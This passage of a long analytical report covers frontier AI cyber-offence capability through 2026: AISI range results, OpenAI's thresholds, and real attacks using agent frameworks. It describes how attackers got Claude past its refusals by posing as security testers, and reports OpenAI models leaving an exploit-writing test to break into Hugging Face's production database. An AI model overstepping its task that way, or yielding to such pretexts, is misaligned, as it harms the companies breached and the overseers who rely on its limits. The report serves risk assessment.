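Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the route in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

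By the same arithmetic as in the 30-step example, raising the share of steps done correctly from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to raise the share of completed attempts from 30% to 60%. Ten attempts are also too few to show that the later version was better. A model with a fixed 45% chance of success on each attempt would have about a one-in-four chance of completing three or fewer out of ten, and about the same chance of completing six or more.

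Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, gives firmer evidence of progress. It focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery. In April, Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack the machinery. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

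AISI uses shorter tasks to track the pace of improvement. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold increase each year. AISI gets a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the research non-profit METR's tests of ordinary programming.

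Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, and the pace became hard to measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. There are only six of these tasks, and AISI has timed human experts on only some of them.

Neither range had any defenders, but AISI announced in April that it would also build hardened ranges, some with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders.

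### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The work took five months, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

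The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows accounts and machines form three separate groups, for corporate work, network management and research, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated machine for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for and blocks suspicious activity. The group that attacked the cabinet maker would have had trouble here, because it relied on an unpatched server and on one saved password that opened every machine it needed.

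Each model started on an attacking machine that could reach the network, but it had no working login. It had to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI gave it no other help and no internet access.

| Range | Protection | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
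| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route | Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with a planted route | Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

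GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months later. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though a version of it had produced the WordPress exploit in July, so skill at breaking a single program was evidently not enough. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them, according to the technical report that Help Net Security quotes. They also combined what they learned from different machines and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

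GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even a 78% success rate, on a network that specialists had spent months protecting, would refute the claim that AI needs an expert to guide it through a long attack.

### How the test differed from a real network

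Some of the conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real network, and others made it harder.

AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services straight away. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can break into a network from outside. That limitation matters less for ransomware groups, which often take over another group's foothold, than for a spy who wants to enter a particular ministry. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from both outside and inside.

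AISI also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a sealed-off part of a machine's memory, where even an intruder who controls the machine can't easily read them. The models were trying to recover a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard may have helped them, depending on the route they took.

The network's patches were also old. They dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the network was at least as far behind as the cabinet maker's server. If a hardened system must have current patches, Zero Energy did not qualify. But the models had no internet access, so they could not read about the flaws that the missing patches would have fixed.

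The most important difference is that nobody responded to the alarms. The length of a typical run would give a security team time to respond only if the team noticed the intruder, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection.

The models' safeguards against misuse were also off. These safeguards limit who can use a model's hacking ability but don't reduce the ability itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 90% chance of getting at least one answer in 26 tries. But one answer isn't enough for a 15-hour attack, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for abuse.

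The company was small and kept everything on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on outside cloud services, including for checking logins. It had no real employees to trick and no forgotten old equipment, which often goes unpatched, so its network was probably harder to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said it may be more secure than many working company networks. The models also had a narrower goal than a criminal would. After taking control of the research systems, a criminal would still have to find the valuable files, copy or lock them, and collect the money.

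AISI regards the results as a minimum. It expects that better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Haigh's post for the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, accompanied the results. He warned against reading them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization", but thought some British company networks might be compromised. These views are compatible because many of those networks are probably less well protected than Zero Energy. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

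### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of hacking ability that roughly match the two positions in this dispute. The company uses the framework to decide how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs.

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. This definition is close to the view that automating part of an attack is enough. That view depends on the automated steps being ones that held attackers back, and the definition includes this condition.

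A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, with no human involvement.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, when somebody gives it only a general goal.

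An AI could reach even the Critical level and still be far from able to hack every system. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the second specifies no number of targets or success rate. Neither mentions a security team that responds to the attack.

OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. So the company takes precautions well before a model can break into many hardened systems, as supporters of the partial-automation view would recommend. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model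 as GPT-6 Astra, its first release rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Some of OpenAI's evidence came from ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about the engine flaws used in the test during training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that version, Astra ran its own code in the engine far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

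The other evidence came from expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra wrote an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In March, Claude Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits had worked only with the sandbox off. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

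One browser and one operating system are narrow evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems. OpenAI was also rating its own product, and Bruce Schneier's complaint about Anthropic, that hinting a model is dangerous can raise a company's valuation, applies to OpenAI too. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, so its caution slowed its own product. AISI, which doesn't sell models, said the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Constantin.

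### Irregular's tests

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and was more reserved about what the model could do. Irregular set 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
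| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were evidently rough. But neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

One flaw that Astra found, in a widely used database program, let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. A third gave control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

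This seems to contradict OpenAI's rating of the same model, perhaps partly because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection and "fully hardened" is a higher standard than the one OpenAI used. The tests also differed in that OpenAI's experts concentrated on a few targets, while Irregular counted successes across a large set.

It is also surprising that a model that solved none of the elite challenges got through Zero Energy eleven times. A network may be easier to break into than its strongest part, because an intruder can look for the weakest of many services and use what it learns on one machine against another. A challenge about a single well-made product may not offer those options.

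Results on Irregular's shorter tasks suggest that Astra has a higher chance than the older GPT-5.6 Sol of succeeding on each attempt (*p* in the earlier formula), but they give little reason to think it has a lower chance of getting caught by a security team (*d*). Astra succeeded on every attempt at attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on every attempt at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

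### Attacks on working companies

In July 2026, several OpenAI models went outside a test of exploit writing they were taking and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

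The incident proves that, months before the Zero Energy results, AI models could already get deep into a working company's systems. It is weaker evidence that they could break into well-defended systems, since a single break-in may depend on one neglected weakness.

In a real attack that autumn, an AI agent failed to breach Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, but compromised two other companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes how the attacker used the agent against Perplexity for two weeks, seeking login credentials that would give access to advanced AI models on Amazon's cloud service.

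On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It guessed at the names of more than 3,300 secret files, and it rotated through more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 internet addresses so that Perplexity couldn't easily block it. Perplexity's AI agent detected the activity and alerted the security team. The company says its checks on outgoing connections and permissions stopped every attempt.

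The same agent got much further at two other companies. At the first, it found a login token that had been deleted from the code but remained in the version history and still worked. The agent used the token to take control of a customer's workspace and obtain cloud credentials there, but these lacked the permissions the attacker wanted. At the second, it logged in to an exposed control page on a demonstration system and installed a program that collected stored passwords.

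Perplexity learned all this because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files on a server that anyone could browse. In those files, the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and it later used 19 of them as starting points for new attempts. So the agent recovered from failure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said in February that AI systems were bad at, but it still made no progress against Perplexity.

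This comparison supports the limits view for strong defences. It also supports the partial-automation view, because the agent did real damage at the weaker companies without having to beat a strong defence. However, Perplexity has an interest in presenting its security well, and a better model might have succeeded where this agent failed. By Perplexity's account, checks built into its systems stopped the agent, so the case is better evidence for hardening systems than for having people monitor them.

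The simulations by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide more useful evidence about defenders who respond during an attack. In them, the best AI defence stopped the attacker completely on two networks. But those defenders both detected the intruder and hardened the machines, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of detection from those of hardening.

### When open-weight models may catch up

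The safeguards on the Astra models protect potential victims only as long as attackers can't get an equally capable model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but usually did it after a few more attempts.

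AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models with older closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap was closing.

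In December the NCSC estimated that open-weight models lag by four to six months and expected ones comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the same lag would put it between mid-March and mid-June.

The later dates are more plausible for attacks on whole networks, because the lag on ranges was longer. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

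The lag could also grow. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump in ability that AISI saw in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. But AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance in its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In Hacktron's October test, three open-weight models failed to adapt a PHP exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been in use since July at the latest, succeeded at that task. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they could easily have failed in October and still catch up on schedule, so the test doesn't settle whether they will.

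If the forecast is right, then from some time in 2027 the absence of safeguards in the Zero Energy test will no longer be a reason to discount its result. A criminal with such a model would still face the other two barriers AISI named, which are gaining initial access and avoiding or outpacing a security team. Many small firms, including the cabinet maker, have no security team.

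## What attackers have done with AI so far

Between September 2025 and early December 2026, attackers handed more and more of their work to AI, while the weaknesses that let them in hardly changed. The record of real attacks therefore contains evidence for both sides of the dispute. This record excludes the Hugging Face break-in because no attacker ordered it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

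The first detailed case is the campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the model. Claude was trained to refuse such work, so the attackers told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

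People chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen logins and sorted the information it found. It needed a person's approval to start attacking a system, to use stolen logins to spread to other systems, and to take the data out.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of requests to its service that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Its two timed examples suggest an even smaller human share. Finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of the operator's. Copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's. At that rate, one operator could in principle keep about twenty intrusions going at once. The real number would be lower, because Claude reported logins that didn't work and people had to check its results.

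Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so its account may leave out work that the group did with other tools.

The group mostly used ordinary open-source tools for testing security and wrote little malware of its own. In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic concluded that the campaign stood out because of the software around the model rather than the number of techniques the attackers asked for. Building such software took a well-resourced group in 2025, but by the following summer anyone could download something similar.

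### AI-written exploits, May to September 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how prominent criminals had joined forces to attack many victims at once. Their exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw was an exception that a programmer had written into the login code, based on a mistaken assumption about what to trust. Conventional testing tools tend to miss this kind of mistake because they mostly look for crashes and mishandled input. A language model can find it by comparing what the code does with what the programmer seems to have intended.

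Google inferred AI's role in the exploit from the style of the code, which had explanatory notes like a textbook's, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. Google had high confidence in this judgement, but no one can tell from style alone how much of the discovery was the AI's rather than a person's. The exploit required a valid password, so the criminals would still have had to obtain one for each victim. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

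Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits that target them. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to build without AI. But attackers, like everyone else, most often used AI to look things up and fix errors.

By the summer, some attackers were using AI for more than the exploit. The security company Sysdig documented an attack that Jones describes in *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk* as the first fully agentic ransomware attack.

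In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Researchers used AI to make working exploits within a day. Four days later, an attacker who probably used AI launched the exploits against hundreds of organisations, according to OKDIARIO's account of Google's findings, *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. The researchers' exploits show that AI could do this work, but not that the attacker used it. It is also unclear how many organisations the attacker got into. Still, a few days is very little time for a firm like the cabinet maker, whose contractor comes only on Fridays.

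In September Google reported that attackers had used AI to build a credential-theft campaign in under six hours. That figure doesn't measure how many passwords they stole. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that around then the more advanced groups were beginning to move from asking models questions to letting agents do the work.

### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

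ARTEX sped up that move. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as a free tool for security teams to test their own networks. An operator gives it a target and a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the goal into tasks for several AI agents, as Shivam explains in *ARTEX explained*. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from another developer. The operator still chooses the victim, the goal and the model, but can leave most of the rest to the software.

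In early November Microsoft described an attack in which an ARTEX agent found a login secret in public code and used it to sign in to an organisation's cloud systems. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from the organisation's store of passwords and keys. A batch of its requests failed because they were in the wrong format, and the agent corrected the mistake about 28 seconds later without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026).

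A script would have stopped at the failed requests unless its author had foreseen that particular error, but the agent could continue without anyone having foreseen it. Marcus Hutchins, who thinks attackers could have automated most intrusions years ago with a simple script, could still fairly call the technique old, because people have always left passwords in public code and a script can search for them.

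GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords, tested how well the agent ARTEX finds them. It hid nine passwords and keys in a simulated code repository, some of them in old versions of files. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, even when the instructions didn't mention passwords. The model then declined to use them, so the test covers only the search.

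In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said attackers had been using the AI tool ARTEX since at least August, in fields from banking to health care. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI warned that people with minimal technical expertise could use the tool to run several complex attacks at once. The table below draws on The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* and TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX*.

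| Victims of attacks linked to ARTEX | Reported result |
|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Theft of personal information about some 67,000 people |
| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts |
| Targets of Vapor Panda, a Chinese group | About 140 breached in 11 days |
| European Commission | Shutdown of two systems, for personnel and medical claims |
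| Three US intelligence agencies | Data theft by unidentified attackers who apparently used ARTEX |

Gaining access to 2,250 accounts does not mean the attackers stole from all of them. These results also don't show how much of the attack ARTEX carried out. The evidence is even more limited for the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. That attack is still under investigation, so it is too early to count it as an example of what AI can do.

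On 25 November, Microsoft named four Chinese and two North Korean state groups that had used ARTEX, an AI offensive framework. The groups had automated target searches, password attacks and the exploitation of web applications. But Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

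Attackers have several similar frameworks. Google saw one called CAIRN in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and a modified version of another, PentAGI, in attacks on Asian organisations between August and October. The security company Kaspersky found attackers using a third, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. OKDIARIO reports that those intruders established themselves in two minutes but took three to four days to control the network. Automation evidently made only the first step very fast, and an attentive school administrator would have had time to react.

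### Cheap models and stolen ones

The attackers using ARTEX mostly didn't rely on the strongest models. The FBI analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they had no noticeable safeguards if the user described the work as security testing. One of them, DeepSeek v4 Flash, refused nothing in the hacking puzzles described earlier and came close to the best score. Russian state hackers have also adapted and retrained open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

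This is a problem for the argument from ability, which is about what the best models can't yet do. An attacker looking for leaked passwords doesn't need a model that can take over a hardened network, and the attackers in the FBI's sample chose a model for its price.

Some attackers steal access to AI instead of paying for it. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. In the most prominent campaign, attackers used stolen access keys to run AI models that searched for more keys to steal. The attacker who failed against Perplexity wanted the same kind of access.

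In cases Mandiant investigated in 2026, victims of stolen AI access faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and the total reached $1 million in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Criminals also resell the stolen access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. At 10 cents, the 73.1 million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra used in a typical run against AISI's hardened network would cost about $7 instead of $168. The lowest price probably buys a much weaker model, but estimates based on official prices may still overstate costs for criminals who buy stolen access, and certainly overstate them for those who steal it.

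### A system that attacks without asking

In the cases where the division of work between people and AI is known, a person still set the target. In November, Google described a system called exploit_agent that could turn a software patch into an attack without a person choosing the steps in between. It started by comparing the code of popular web applications before and after each patch.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that attackers now use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which is slow, tedious work for a person. Patches suit AI well because the changes point to the flaw being fixed, which leaves less to read. Finding a zero-day may require searching the entire program.

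Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims, and programs for guessing passwords, exploring victims' networks and removing other intruders' back doors. Some comments in a settings file were in Russian, and the records suggested an interest in French websites, mainly those in media, entertainment and education. A person had therefore built the system, given it access to several models and probably influenced which websites it attacked.

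Google said that the system found and exploited flaws "without a human in the loop", but didn't show that the AI also carried out the steps after the break-in by itself. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google also didn't say how many organisations were affected or establish that one of the system's exploits led to the stolen data. The thief could have guessed some of the passwords instead. A comment in the settings file called the system a "pilot", so its operator may still have been testing it.

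Supporters of the limits view can also point out that exploit_agent targeted n-days, so installing the patch would have stopped it. But many organisations are slow to patch. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, found in its 2026 annual study of data breaches that organisations had patched only 26% of the flaws the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Jones. He works for a security company that benefits when firms worry about patching, but the figures are Verizon's. If defenders are patching less while attackers need less time to write an exploit, attacks on known flaws can become more dangerous even if the methods stay the same.

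### Why exploited zero-days rose

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. It counted about 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, including 22 in August 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, August accounts for most of the increase, because the other seven months averaged about 9.4.

The August figure is unlikely to be pure chance. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But they don't appear independently, because attackers often combine flaws, and a campaign that chains two unpatched flaws adds two to the count.

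AI may well have contributed, since Google had already seen one zero-day exploit in May that it attributed to AI. But the monthly count doesn't record how attackers found each flaw, and there are other possible causes:

- Defenders may have become better at noticing. A zero-day enters the count only after somebody detects the attack, so better detection raises the number even if attackers do nothing new.
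- Researchers may have uncovered more old attacks. Publicly disclosed flaws nearly doubled between January and August, and each new one gives defenders something to look for in past records.
- Attackers may have hurried to use flaws they had been saving. A secret flaw is worth less when researchers with AI might find and patch it next week.

In the last case, AI would be partly responsible even if no attacker had used it. The count is therefore good evidence that defenders faced more zero-days in August, but weak evidence that attackers' use of AI caused the increase. One high month also isn't enough to establish a trend.

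### Old weaknesses, found faster

The frameworks mostly exploited problems much simpler than zero-days. On 24 November the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, published guidance on them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). NCSC staff had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the hacking tools the AI agents used gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

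The weaknesses included leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords, careless settings and badly protected connections between programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that, according to the NCSC, the frameworks were not even relying on known software flaws. PaperCut and exploit_agent are exceptions, so this pattern fits what the NCSC saw in Britain but not every AI-assisted attack.

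These attacks differed from earlier ones in how the agents worked. The agents were faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Both sides can claim this finding because it covers both the kind of attack and the number of attacks. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a forgotten password somewhere in public. If attackers find and use 2% of the passwords in a year, they break into 20 firms. If AI agents search thoroughly enough to raise that to 40%, attackers break into 400. The weakness is the same in both cases, and each firm could have prevented the break-in by changing its password.

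Supporters of the limits view would be right that AI has given attackers no new powers in this example, and that a firm without a forgotten password is as safe as before. But there are twenty times as many victims, and the partial-automation view better describes this overall risk, because a firm's owner suffers just as much from an old weakness as from a new one.

The example assumes that attackers used to leave most of these passwords unused. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks they did because skilled attackers were too scarce to bother with obscure firms, which is also the reason Zhuo and colleagues give. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), AI agents are cheap enough to examine an obscure firm's old websites and forgotten programs closely. The attacks on schools in Africa and Latin America fit this description.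 But criminals attacked schools before they had AI, so a few such cases can't show that attackers now reach victims they would once have ignored.

The NCSC has not published a figure for its "marked rise". Its annual review lists 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro. But those figures cover the year to 31 August 2026, so they end just before the rise began.

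### How much the reporters can see

Much of this record comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike are the best available sources because they can monitor an enormous number of computers, but they also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Anthropic, which sells AI, used its account of the espionage campaign to recommend AI for defence.

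Government agencies have less reason to exaggerate, and their findings are similar. According to Help Net Security, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded by November to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. But the agencies are not entirely independent sources. The FBI's count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet, for example, reportedly came from a private company, Censys.

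Installation counts don't show how common the attacks are. Check Point, another security company, identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control pages. Infrawatch, which monitors internet infrastructure, found 8,105 machines running frameworks of this kind. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers, one criminal may run dozens, and other installations sit behind firewalls where nobody can count them. Taking the software down doesn't help much. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from public view on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating, and by late November Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants.

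Investigators also learn most about careless attackers. Google could examine exploit_agent, and Perplexity could read its attacker's files, because somebody had left a server open. Check Point got into the databases of ten ARTEX installations because their operators had set them up badly. Attackers who make such mistakes are probably less skilled than average, so careful groups may be able to do more with AI than the public record shows.

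Hutchins complains that AI attacks get the headlines, which could make them seem more common than they are. In September he judged AI-automated attacks "extremely rare". He may have been right then, since ARTEX was about two months old and intrusions with it surged only in October. His judgement is much harder to defend after CISA's account in November, but nobody has published the share of all attacks that AI carries out, and it could still be small. Microsoft and the NCSC agree with Hutchins that the methods are old.

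One reason to take Google's November warning seriously is that the company had been much calmer in the spring. In March its subsidiary Mandiant played down AI's part in the breaches of 2025, even though emphasizing it could have attracted more customers. Google changed its assessment within eight months, after its investigators had seen attackers use these frameworks against real victims.

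## Whether defenders gain as much from the same tools

Defenders can run the same models as attackers, so automating part of an attack raises the overall risk only if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. AI that makes flaws easier to find helps both sides. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as there is a working exploit, while a defender is usually no safer until somebody has written and installed a patch.

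### What defenders can do that attackers can't

The maker of a program has its source code and can search it for flaws before releasing the program. The maker can also fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer. After that, no attacker can use the flaw against an updated machine.

How much this helps depends on how thoroughly each side searches. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them independently. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders missed:

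usable flaws = 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10% of them independently. Attackers then have about 9 that defenders missed. If better tools let both sides find 50%, attackers have 25. At 90% they are back to 9, and at 99% they have about one. Equal improvements therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a similar result from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), that extra investment tends to favour attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot.

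Firefox seems to be moving towards the better end of that range. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high-severity. Mozilla's system tells a model that a particular piece of code contains a bug and has it write a test that triggers the bug. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so fixing the bugs still took a lot of human work.

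Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of crash are exploitable and fixes them, usually without building an exploit to check, which saves a step that attackers can't skip. The models tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before, but Mozilla had since closed it by changing the design. Such a change can block attacks through flaws that nobody has found yet.

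Defenders can also have AI attack their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks doing this to a copy of their research platform that held no real data. They gave the models the access of an ordinary researcher, and one model combined five steps to reach other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI closed it.

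An intruder with the same access could have found the route for the same £150. AISI's advantage was that it could look first, with the source code and no need to avoid detection. An intruder might have gone undetected anyway, because a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it. AISI also had engineers who could judge the findings, and the cabinet maker has none.

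### A backlog of unpatched flaws

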